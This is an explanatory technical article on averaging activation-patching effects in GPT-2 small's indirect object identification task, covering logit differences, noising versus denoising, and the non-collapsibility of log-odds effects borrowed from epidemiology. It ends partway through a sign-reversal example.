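# Averaging activation-patching effects across prompts: non-collapsibility and effect heterogeneity

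## What activation patching measures on one prompt, and what gets averaged

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of one internal part with that part's output on another input, and measures how the network's answer changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It and its close variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

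Most of this work concerns language models. Researchers seldom care about a single sentence, so they usually repeat the experiment on many and report the mean effect of each part of the model. Whether that mean is a fair description depends on what a single experiment measures and how averaging changes it.

### One experiment, step by step

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, does this on a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They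 generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) still describe the resulting account of IOI as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its output at each token is a vector, called the head's activation. The model adds this vector to a running sum. Later layers take this sum as input, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum. A researcher can use activation patching to measure how much one head matters on one sentence.

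1. Clean run. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The researcher records a metric, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Corrupted run. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "John". The researcher stores the activation of the head under study, for instance head 9 in layer 9.
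3. Patched run. The model reads the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches that head, the software overwrites its activation with the stored one. Everything later in the network recomputes from the altered value.
4. Comparison. The researcher subtracts the metric in the clean run from the metric in the patched run.

The two prompts deliberately have the same number of tokens and differ in only one word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heads that detect that the text is English, or that a name should come next, behave the same way in both runs, so replacing their activations changes little.

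*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives real values for a nearly identical pair. On "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the metric for GPT-2 small was 3.34. With "Mary" in place of the second "John", it was −3.20. Changing one word therefore moves the metric by about 6.5, and patching one head typically moves it a small part of that way. If patching a head moved the metric from 3.34 to 2.90, that head's effect on this pair would be −0.44.

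### Logits, probabilities and odds

The scores in this example are logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary:

P(Mary) = exp(logit(Mary)) / Σ exp(logit(token))

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking logarithms gives

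logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln( P(Mary) / P(John) )

The left-hand side is the logit difference, the usual metric for IOI. The right-hand side is a kind of log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). Here the denominator is P(John) instead of 1 − P(Mary), so the logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John" and not with the rest of the vocabulary.

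The logit difference between the two names can be far from the log-odds of the correct one. For a similar prompt, in which John hands over a bottle of milk and "Mary" is again the right continuation, TransformerLens lists a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John", with probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, which corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The remaining quarter of the probability goes to "the", "them", "his" and thousands of other tokens. Against all other tokens, including "John", the odds of "Mary" are only about 2.3 to 1, and the log-odds are ln(0.7007 / 0.2993), or 0.85. The logit difference equals the log-odds of "Mary" only if the probabilities of the two names are rescaled to add up to 100%, which gives "Mary" 93.9%.

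The two quantities can also change separately. If a patch raised the logits of both names by 1 on this prompt, the logit difference would stay at 2.74, but the probability of "Mary" would rise from 70% to about 83%, and its log-odds against the rest of the vocabulary from 0.85 to 1.62. It is useful for IOI that the logit difference ignores such shifts, because researchers are more interested in how the model chooses between the names than in how it comes to predict a name at all. But a large logit difference need not come with a high probability. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the correct name ahead of the other in 99.3% of cases, but a mean probability for the correct name of just 49%.

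### Noising and denoising

The four steps above put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is called noising. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one activation to its clean value to see how far the metric recovers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the technique in its denoising form, which the TransformerLens tutorial also uses. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising is now the default for measuring the importance of components.

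Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep a behaviour going, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two can give different results. If a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B carry clean values, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If a clean value in either A or B is enough, noising A does no harm while B is intact, and denoising A restores the answer.

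The gap can be wide in a real model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured it for head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output. Across 1,000 prompt pairs, restoring this head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by an average of 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.29. They attribute the gap to interaction effects, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

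Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. When the corruption instead swaps "John" and "Mary", averaging can remove the difference between denoising and noising. The eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial come in such swapped pairs, and each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted. Denoising one member of a pair is then the same patched run as noising the other, with the sign of the metric reversed. The two directions can therefore give means of the same size even if they differ on every prompt.

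### From one prompt pair to an average

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the noising effect in a form that makes its ingredients explicit. Let x be the clean prompt, x_corr the corrupted one, e a component, and M_e(x) the activation of e when the model reads x. Let Y(x, m) be the metric when the model reads x with the activation of e set to m. The per-prompt effect is

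S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

The first term is the metric on the patched run and the second is the metric on the clean run. A component that supports the correct answer therefore gets a negative score, because corrupting it lowers the metric. Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their helpful heads get positive scores. It helps to check the convention before comparing numbers from two papers.

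S has three arguments, and the third, the corrupted prompt, matters as much as the others. For example, head 5 in layer 5 helps detect that a name has occurred before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 heads by mean noising effect. This head came second when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, which removes the duplication. It fell outside the top 26 when the corruption only swapped the names, because one of them still occurred twice.

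The average effect is the expectation of S over some distribution D of prompt pairs:

μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x_corr) ], with (x, x_corr) drawn from D

In practice, researchers estimate μ_e by the mean over a finite set of pairs. μ_e resembles the average treatment effect in a clinical trial, with prompts as patients and the patch as the drug.

The analogy fails because a patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Trials therefore report averages instead of individual effects. An average gain of two points can come from a drug that gives everyone two points, or from one that gives half the patients six points and makes the other half worse by two. The outcomes in the two arms of the trial alone cannot distinguish these cases.

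A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the patch. Because the weights are fixed, the same prompt gives the same logits every time, apart from rounding. Méloux and colleagues note that, for a fixed input and a fixed corruption, one can compute the causal effect exactly by running the model under each condition. After 1,000 pairs, the researcher has 1,000 individual effects per head and can look at their spread, their signs and which sentences have large effects.

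Activation patching also avoids confounding by prompt, because each prompt is run both with and without the patch. In observational medicine, by contrast, people who take a drug may be older or sicker than people who do not, so a raw comparison confounds the drug's effect with those differences. Comparisons between groups of prompts can still be confounded. If a head matters more in sentences about stores than in sentences about parks, the cause may be the place or something else that differs between the templates.

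There are decent reasons for choosing to average. A circuit, the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour, should hold for IOI in general, not just for one sentence about apples. Single pairs also have quirks. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out that "John" is a more common token than "Mary" and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the "John" logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of a typical logit difference. Averaging a sentence with a copy that swaps the names cancels this bias. The clean logit differences in the TransformerLens tutorial show how much this can matter.

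| Names in the prompt | First name correct | Second name correct | Mean of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 3.34 | 3.20 | 3.27 |
| Tom, James | 2.71 | 3.80 | 3.25 |
| Dan, Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 | 3.50 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.60 | 5.77 | 4.18 |

The metric ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 on single prompts, but the pair means range only from 3.25 to 4.18. S, however, is the difference in the metric between two runs on the same prompt, so a constant bias at the output has already cancelled. Averaging S across prompts removes variation in the effect itself, such as a head copying "Amy" more strongly than "Martin". Whether that variation is noise or a finding depends on the question being asked.

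The distribution D is also a choice. The 15 templates and the name list define the IOI population, whereas a clinical trial's patient population exists independently of the trial. A different mix of templates would change μ_e even if every individual S stayed the same.

### What researchers do with the average

Activation patching results are most often shown as a heatmap with one cell per attention head, with layers on one axis and heads on the other. In the TransformerLens tutorial, each cell is a mean over eight prompts. The function that calculates the metric can return per-prompt values, but it returns the mean by default, and the patching loops use that default.

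Other researchers use the mean effects to select heads. Zhang and Nanda averaged effects over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by mean effect and compared the top 26 with the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues had looked for heads whose replacement changed the average logit difference, using a variant of patching that restricts which later components the replaced activation can reach.

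They then used another average to test the circuit. When they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with mean values, the average logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. Because this change is a difference between two means, a shortfall on some sentences can offset an excess on others. Méloux and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a pipeline in which a selection rule, such as a threshold, picks a circuit from the averaged scores. The pipeline doesn't use the individual effects after averaging them, although in GPT-2 small the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often close to half its mean.

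A single number per head thus rests on two decisions. The first is which scale to use for the effect. This matters because the average of per-prompt log-odds effects does not equal the log-odds effect on pooled probabilities, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility. The second is to use one value for prompts on which the head may do different things. Interpreting an averaged patching result therefore requires knowing its scale and how much the effect varies between prompts on that scale.

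## Why log-odds effects do not average to the pooled log-odds effect

A researcher who has patched one attention head on many IOI prompts can summarise the result on the log-odds scale in two ways. The average effect is the mean change in log-odds across prompts. The pooled log-odds effect is found by averaging the probability of the correct name over all prompts, once without the patch and once with it, then converting both averages to log-odds and subtracting. The two numbers usually differ, even if the patch changes the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt.

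The arithmetic is simplest with the probabilities of the two names rescaled to add up to 100%, so that log-odds and logit difference coincide. A logit difference of z then corresponds to a probability of

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep around z = 0 and flat at both ends.

### A uniform effect that shrinks when pooled

Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, and patching the head lowers it by 2 on every prompt.

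| | Clean logit difference | Patched logit difference | Clean probability | Patched probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Second half | 0 | −2 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0.741 | 0.500 |

Every per-prompt effect is −2, so the average effect is −2. The patch lowers the mean probability from 0.741 to 0.5, which in log-odds is a fall from ln(0.741 / 0.259) = 1.05 to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the pooled log-odds effect is −1.05. In terms of odds ratios, the patch multiplies the odds of the correct name by 0.14 on each prompt but multiplies the pooled odds by 0.35.

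The discrepancy arises because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A drop of 2 logits lowers the probability by only 10 percentage points for the first half of the prompts, which start on the flat upper end, and by 38 points for the second half. The mean loss is 24 points. A single prompt that started at the mean probability of 0.741 would lose the same 24 points after a drop of 1.05 logits, because that drop falls entirely on the steep middle of the curve. Averaging the probabilities before converting them to log-odds treats the whole set as that one prompt, so the pooled effect is a drop of 1.05 logits rather than 2.

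### Which effect measures are collapsible

Statisticians have known since at least the 1970s that odds ratios behave this way. Didelez and Stensrud, in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures*, call an effect measure collapsible over a variable if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the variable's subgroups. Strict collapsibility requires only that if the measure has the same value in every subgroup, it also has that value for the whole population. Despite its name, this condition is weaker, because a weighted average of identical numbers is that number. Writers on odds ratios often say "collapsible" when they mean "strictly collapsible".

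In the example, the population is the full set of prompts, the subgroups are the two halves, the treatment is the patch and the outcome is the correct name. Epidemiologists call the probability of an outcome its risk, and they usually compare risks using their difference, their ratio or the ratio of their odds.

The risk difference is −0.101 in the first half and −0.381 in the second. Their mean, weighted by each subgroup's share of the prompts, is −0.241, which equals the change in the mean probability. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet et al., 2023) calls measures with this property directly collapsible.

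The risk ratio is also collapsible, but with different weights. It is 0.897 in the first half and 0.238 in the second. Their plain mean is 0.568, but the pooled ratio is 0.5 / 0.741 = 0.675. Weighting each half by its share of the total clean probability of the correct name recovers the pooled ratio. The first half's share is 0.982 / 1.482, or 66%, and 0.66 × 0.897 + 0.34 × 0.238 gives 0.675 up to rounding. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights for both the risk difference and the risk ratio and show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

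In the 4-and-0 example, no weighted average of the effects in the two halves equals the pooled effect. Both halves have an odds ratio of 0.14, so every weighted average is 0.14, but the pooled odds ratio is 0.35. On the log scale, every weighted average is −2, but the pooled effect is −1.05. Colnet and colleagues list both the odds ratio and its logarithm as non-collapsible.

Colnet and colleagues also call a measure logic-respecting if its population value always lies between its smallest and largest subgroup values. All collapsible measures are logic-respecting, and so are some non-collapsible ones, but the odds ratio is not. The number needed to treat, which is the reciprocal of the risk difference, is logic-respecting but not collapsible. Its analogue for patching is the number of prompts one must patch to lose one correct answer, which is 9.9 in the first half, 2.6 in the second and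 4.1 overall. The overall number lies between the other two, but the weights that produce it depend on the effect of the patch. Colnet and colleagues' definition of collapsibility lets the weights depend only on the subgroups and their untreated outcomes.

Kenah (2023), in *Rothman diagrams*, plots each subgroup's untreated risk on the horizontal axis and its treated risk on the vertical axis. The two halves of the prompts are the points (0.982, 0.881) and (0.5, 0.119). Pooling averages the coordinates, so the pooled point (0.741, 0.5) lies halfway along the straight line between them. Points with the same risk difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same risk ratio, so pooling subgroups that share either value preserves it. Points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve, and the straight line between two of them passes closer than the curve does to the diagonal on which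 the treatment has no effect. Kenah shows that a measure is collapsible, in the strict sense, exactly when all its contour lines are straight.

### Non-collapsibility is not confounding

An effect can change when an analyst splits the data into subgroups, even if the original comparison was unbiased. In *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) warn that people use the word "confounding" for at least three concepts and often treat bias and non-collapsibility as the same thing. They define a comparison between a treated group A and an untreated group B as confounded when B's outcome differs from the outcome A would have had without treatment.

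Activation patching needs no group B, because the clean run gives A's untreated outcome. Prompt differences therefore confound neither the −1.05 nor the −2. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities, so adding prompts with the same mix of logit differences would not make them equal.

Kenah illustrates both phenomena with data on 1,314 women in Newcastle upon Tyne. Over 20 years, 24% of the smokers and 31% of the nonsmokers died, which makes smoking look protective, but the nonsmokers were older. Among women aged 18 to 64 at the start, 18% of smokers and 12% of nonsmokers died. Among those aged 65 or over, about 86% of each group died. Standardizing both groups to the age distribution of the whole sample gives risks of 31% for smokers and 26% for nonsmokers. Confounding by age had reversed the sign of the crude risk difference, which is a collapsible measure.

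Non-collapsibility has a much smaller effect on the odds ratio in these data. Fitting one odds ratio to both age groups gives 1.537. Kenah assumes that this is the true value in each group and computes the overall odds ratio for populations with various mixes of the two. No population has confounding, because smokers and nonsmokers always have the same age distribution. The overall odds ratio still drops as low as 1.229, in a population with about 48% younger women, but it never falls below 1. Non-collapsibility alone therefore could not have produced the crude odds ratio of 0.685 in the real data.

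We would expect a pooled log-odds effect to differ from the effects within templates whenever the model's confidence in the name varies across prompts, so such a difference is not evidence of a flawed patching comparison.

### How large the attenuation is

The size of the gap depends on how much the probabilities vary between prompts. Let z be a prompt's clean logit difference, and suppose a patch adds the same amount t to every prompt's logit difference. The probability on a prompt is then p = σ(z + t). Let P be the mean of p over all prompts, and let L = ln(P / (1 − P)) be the pooled log-odds. The rate at which L changes with t determines the gap.

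1. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so P changes at the rate E[p(1 − p)], where E is the mean over prompts.
2. The log-odds of P change at the rate 1 / (P(1 − P)) as P changes.
3. By the chain rule, L changes with t at the rate E[p(1 − p)] / (P(1 − P)).
4. The numerator equals P − E[p²]. Since E[p²] = Var(p) + P², this is P(1 − P) − Var(p).

The result is

dL/dt = 1 − Var(p) / (P(1 − P))

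The rate is 1 if p is the same on every prompt. It is below 1 whenever p varies.

Suppose the model picks one of the two names at random according to its probabilities. Whether it picks the correct name on a random prompt then has variance P(1 − P). Of this variance, Var(p) comes from some prompts being easier than others, and the rest comes from randomness within prompts. The fraction is the within-prompt share of the variance. If every prompt's log-odds shift by the same small amount, the pooled log-odds shift by approximately that amount times the fraction.

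In the 4-and-0 example, the rate starts at 0.70, falls to 0.51 halfway through the shift, when the logit differences are 3 and −1, and ends at 0.42. Its average over the shift is about 0.53, and multiplying that average by the shift of −2 gives the −1.05 from before.

The same expression appears in the literature on clinical trials. Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, take it from a 1998 paper by Neuhaus, who derived it as the factor by which a small treatment effect shrinks when the analyst omits a variable that predicts the outcome. (They write that the factor is zero when the variable has no influence, but their formula gives 1, which leaves the effect unchanged.) Neuhaus's result concerns effects close to zero. For a known uniform shift, one can also calculate large effects by applying the formula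 at each point along the shift and adding up the changes.

Often an analyst knows only the spread of the logit differences. For baselines that follow a normal distribution, Zeger, Liang and Albert published an approximation in 1988, which Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, write out for a single covariate. If s is the standard deviation of the clean logit differences, it becomes

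pooled log-odds effect ≈ t / √(1 + 0.35 s²)

With s = 2 and t = −2, the approximation gives −1.29, which is close to the −1.24 from numerical integration for a normal distribution with a mean of 2. The 4-and-0 prompts have the same mean and standard deviation but a pooled effect of −1.05, so the shape of the distribution also matters.

The approximation also leaves out the mean of the logit differences, which can matter more. Wang and colleagues report a mean IOI logit difference of 3.56, with the correct name ahead on 99.3% of prompts. If the differences were normally distributed, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. Under the approximation, a uniform shift would then shrink to 76% of its size, while the exact formula gives about 86% for a small shift.

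The attenuation is weaker because the model is confident on most IOI prompts. When the probability of the wrong name is close to zero, its odds almost equal its probability, so the odds ratio is close to a ratio of two error probabilities. Colnet and colleagues, who call this ratio the survival ratio, prove that it is collapsible. Attenuation is therefore mild when the model performs a behaviour almost perfectly on all prompts, and severe when it performs well on some prompts and poorly on others. Very damaging patches can move a prompt set from the first situation towards the second, as in the example, where the rate dropped from 0.70 to 0.42.

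### What attenuation cannot do

The rate dL/dt is always positive, because p(1 − p) is positive for any finite logit difference. So if a patch lowers the logit difference by the same amount on every prompt, it must also lower the pooled log-odds. Kenah makes the same point about odds ratios in general, that non-collapsibility moves them towards the value for no effect but never past it.

If patching each head shifts the logit difference by a constant amount across the same set of prompts, ranking heads by pooled log-odds effect gives the same order as ranking them by average effect. For example, if patching one head lowers every logit difference by 2 and patching another lowers every logit difference by 1, the first head has the larger effect on both measures. The ratio between the two effects may differ, however.

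The guarantee does not extend to heads measured on different prompts. If every prompt had a clean logit difference of 2, a uniform shift of −1.5 would have a pooled effect of −1.5. That is larger in magnitude than the −1.05 that a shift of −2 produced on the 4-and-0 prompts, although both sets of prompts have the same mean clean logit difference. A researcher comparing pooled effects across two papers could therefore rank the heads in the wrong order.

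Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*, describes the same problem for comparisons between clinical trials. A patient characteristic that affects outcomes but not the drug's effect on the log-odds scale can still change a trial's odds ratio. The equivalent in patching would be a template that makes the correct name easier to predict without changing the head's contribution.

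Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026), in *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation*, demonstrate non-collapsibility in a simulation. They generated 100 datasets of 10,000 individuals over five time points. The treatment always raised the log-odds of the outcome by 1, but the individuals who remained eligible became more alike over time, so the estimated odds ratio rose from one time point to the next, approaching the true value of exp(1), or about 2.7. When they repeated the experiment with a continuous outcome and compared means, the estimate was stable at 1.

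When effects vary across prompts, the guarantee also fails on a single set of prompts. The pooled effect can then differ in sign from the average effect, and heads can change rank between metrics, because each metric weights prompts differently.

### Mean logit differences average exactly

One might conclude from all this that researchers should not average logit differences, since logit differences are log-odds and log-odds effects are non-collapsible. This is a mistake. The usual summary in activation patching is the mean of per-prompt logit differences. For this purpose, the logit difference is just a number attached to each prompt, like a patient's blood pressure. The mean of the changes always equals the change in the means:

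E[ z_patched − z_clean ] = E[ z_patched ] − E[ z_clean ]

In the example, the mean logit difference falls from 2 to 0, and the mean of the per-prompt effects is −2. Remiro-Azócar derives the corresponding result for a linear model with a constant treatment effect, but the identity above holds however much the head's contribution varies between prompts. Averaging the effects within each template, then weighting each template by its share of the prompts, gives the same overall mean. Non-collapsibility therefore does not affect heatmaps of mean logit differences.

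Karlson and Jann attribute the difference between the two kinds of odds ratio to whether the averaging happens on the log-odds scale or the probability scale. Computing any quantity on each prompt and then averaging gives a collapsible measure, but averaging first and then applying a nonlinear function, such as the log-odds, generally does not.

| Patching metric | How to compute the effect | Effect in the 4-and-0 example | Collapsible? |
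|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | Change in the mean of z | −2 | Yes, weighted by share of prompts |
| Mean probability | Change in the mean of p | −0.241 | Yes, weighted by share of prompts |
| Accuracy | Change in the share of prompts with z above 0 | −0.25, counting a tie as half correct | Yes, weighted by share of prompts |
| Pooled odds ratio | Ratio of the odds of the mean p | 0.35, or −1.05 in log-odds | No |

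Converting a mean logit difference to a probability can misstate both the mean probability and the probability on individual prompts. On these prompts, the mean logit difference falls from 2 to 0, which converts to a fall in probability from σ(2) = 0.881 to σ(0) = 0.5, or 38 percentage points. The mean probability actually starts at 0.741 and falls by 24 points. No prompt starts at 0.881 either, since the prompts start at 0.982 and 0.5.

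A patch's effect on accuracy can differ even more from its effect on the mean logit difference. If the IOI logit differences were normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation used above, a patch that lowered all of them by 2 would remove more than half of the mean, but the correct name would still have the higher logit on about 86% of prompts.

The opposite error is to treat a pooled effect as if it applied to individual prompts. In *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023) found this error in medicine, where researchers had used odds ratios from whole trials to predict how individual patients would respond. In the 4-and-0 example, subtracting 1.05 from each clean logit difference gives predicted patched probabilities of 0.95 and 0.26, but the true values are 0.88 and 0.12. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath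 point out that using the pooled effect this way is least accurate when untreated risks vary a lot between patients, which is also when individual predictions would be most useful.

Which number to report depends on the question. Karlson and Jann consider both pooled and conditional odds ratios valid, but they recommend the pooled one for most sociological work. This is partly because the conditional odds ratio changes with each variable the analyst adds to the model, so a population has any number of conditional odds ratios but only one pooled odds ratio.

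This argument has less force for activation patching, because an interpretability researcher can condition on the prompt itself, whereas a sociologist never has a complete list of what makes two people differ. Once the model and the pair of prompts are fixed, nothing else varies. The per-prompt effect is therefore a natural place to stop conditioning, and it is the relevant quantity for someone who wants to know what a head adds to the computation. Someone who wants to know how much worse the model would be at the task without the head needs a pooled quantity. For that purpose, the change in mean probability is a more direct answer than a pooled odds ratio, and its units are easier to interpret.

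But collapsibility is only one desirable property of a metric. Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, note that applying an odds ratio to a new baseline always gives a valid probability, while applying a risk difference may not. For example, a head that lowers the mean probability of the correct name by 24 points on one set of prompts cannot lower it by 24 points on a prompt where it starts at 10%.

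### Logistic regression with and without prompt intercepts

Non-collapsibility is most likely to enter a patching study unnoticed through logistic regression. This is a standard method for relating a right-or-wrong outcome to a treatment. An analyst might record whether the model gave the correct name in each run and fit

log-odds(correct) = a + b × patched

where "patched" is 1 in patched runs and 0 in clean runs. The coefficient b looks like the effect of the patch on the log-odds. Li and colleagues call this the unadjusted model. Since it has a single intercept a for all prompts, b is the pooled log-odds effect.

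Suppose that the 4-and-0 set contains 1,000 prompts, and that the model answers each once without the patch and once with it, choosing between the two names at random according to their probabilities. On average, it gives 741 correct answers in the clean runs and 500 in the patched runs, so the regression returns a b of about −1.05. To target the −2 that the patch subtracts on every prompt, the model needs an intercept a_i for each prompt i:

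log-odds(correct on prompt i) = a_i + b × patched

An intercept for each template would not be enough if confidence also varies within templates. If every template had equal numbers of prompts at 4 and at 0, the coefficient would still be −1.05. Jansen and colleagues make the equivalent point about patients, that an odds ratio within a subgroup is still an average over every predictor of the outcome that the analyst did not condition on.

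Fitting 1,000 intercepts by ordinary maximum likelihood biases the estimate of b, because each intercept is estimated from only two answers. Prompts with the same result in both runs carry no information about b, since moving a_i towards plus or minus infinity fits them whatever the value of b. On a prompt whose answer changed, the best-fitting a_i is −b/2, so the fitted log-odds in the patched run are b/2. The fit then matches b/2 to a quantity that should equal b, so the estimate comes out at about −4, twice the true effect.

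Conditional logistic regression avoids this by removing the intercepts. With one clean and one patched answer per prompt, it counts the prompts on which the answer changed. In the example, we expect about 279 prompts to go from right to wrong and about 38 from wrong to right. The estimate is −ln(279 / 38) ≈ −1.99, or exactly −2 with unrounded counts. Sampling many answers per prompt would also make the ordinary fit more reliable.

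Adding prompt-level information may increase the standard error of b, but that alone is not a reason to leave the information out. Li and colleagues explain that, in randomised trials, adjusting for a predictor of the outcome increases the standard error but increases the coefficient by more, so the test for an effect becomes more powerful. Their calculation assumes that each patient receives only one treatment. In a patching study, each prompt appears in both conditions, so the exact gain does not carry over, and an analyst who treats the two runs as independent observations will get the wrong standard error.

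The attenuation results assume that the outcome is a probability or a random draw from it. Language model evaluations often record the model's top choice instead, so each run's outcome is deterministic. A patch that lowers every logit difference can then turn right answers into wrong ones but never the reverse. If any answer changes, the estimate of b in a model with prompt intercepts diverges to minus infinity. Without prompt intercepts, b is finite, but it measures how many prompts' logit differences crossed zero, and it can be larger in magnitude than the shift in the logit difference. In the hypothetical normal version of IOI, a uniform shift of −2 in the logit difference lowers accuracy from 99.3% to about 86%, a change of −3.1 in log-odds.

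Most patching experiments do not need a regression, because the researcher has the logits of both names in both runs and can average the change in the logit difference directly. Logistic regression is mainly useful when the only available outcome is whether a longer generated answer was right. In that case, it helps to sample several answers to each prompt, keep the prompt labels, and state whether b describes individual prompts or the pooled set.

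## Choosing the metric: each one weights prompts differently

If patching a head shifts the logit difference by the same amount on every prompt, switching from logits to probabilities changes the size of the average effect but not the ranking of heads on those prompts. When the effect varies across prompts, as it does in practice, the metric also determines which prompts get the most weight in the average.

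### How much each prompt counts

As in the previous section, let the probabilities of the two names add up to 100%, so that a prompt with logit difference z has probability p = σ(z). Suppose a patch changes the logit difference on that prompt by a small amount δ. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. Averaging over prompts gives

change in mean probability ≈ E[ p(1 − p) δ ]

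Patching changes the mean logit difference by E[δ], where δ is the shift in logit difference on each prompt. For small shifts, it changes the mean probability by about E[p(1 − p)δ], where p is the model's probability of choosing the correct answer over the alternative before patching. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain.

The same reasoning applies to other metrics. The log-probability of the correct name, ln p, has slope 1 − p, so prompts that the model gets wrong count most. The KL divergence measures how far the patched output distribution is from the clean one, and is about ½p(1 − p)δ² for small shifts. It also gives more weight to undecided prompts, but squaring δ discards its sign. Accuracy changes only on prompts where the logit difference crosses zero.

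| Metric | Effect of a small shift δ on one prompt | Multiplier at z = 4 | at z = 0 | at z = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | δ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | (1 − p) δ | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) δ | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| KL divergence | ½ p(1 − p) δ² | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| Accuracy | ±1 if z crosses 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | depends on the sign of δ | 0 |

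These weights can be very unequal on ordinary prompts. If a researcher scored small noising effects on the eight prompts of the TransformerLens tutorial by mean probability, the prompt with a clean logit difference of 1.72 would carry 37% of the total weight, and the prompt with 5.77 would carry less than 1%. With logit differences, each of the eight would carry 12.5%.

The model's fixed preference for some names cancels out of per-prompt effects measured in logits. It still affects those measured in probability, because it shifts the baseline, which determines how much weight each prompt gets.

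For larger patches, the exact multiplier is the average slope between z and z + δ. For a shift of −2 from a baseline of 4, the formula gives a probability drop of 0.035, but the actual drop is 0.101 because the patch moves the prompt towards the steep part of the curve. From a baseline of 0, the formula gives a drop of 0.5, and the actual drop is 0.381. The prompt at 0 therefore counts about 14 times as much as the prompt at 4 for a tiny patch, but less than 4 times as much for a shift of −2.

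Accuracy is the most selective of these metrics. In the normal approximation to IOI from the previous section, lowering every logit difference by 0.44, or 12% of the mean, changes the answer on less than 1% of prompts. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily dismiss a head with this effect.

### Whether an effect varies depends on the scale

The shift of −2 in the 4-and-0 example is uniform in logits, but it lowers the probability almost four times as much on the undecided prompts as on the confident ones. Conversely, a patch that lowers the probability by 0.10 on every prompt changes the logit by −1.99 on the confident prompts and −0.41 on the undecided ones.

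So "this head matters more on ambiguous sentences" can be true on one scale and false on the other for the same runs, which means a claim about effect heterogeneity is incomplete unless it names the metric.

Some claims do carry over. Because σ is an increasing function, a patch that raises the logit difference on a prompt also raises the two-name probability on it, and a patch with no effect on one has no effect on the other. If a head helps on some prompts and hurts on others, it does so on both scales. (This need not hold for the raw probability of the correct token, since a patch can favour "Mary" over "John" while moving probability from both names to "the".)

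### A sign reversal and a rank reversal

Suppose patching a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the first half of the same 4-and-0 prompts and subtracts 1 on the second half.

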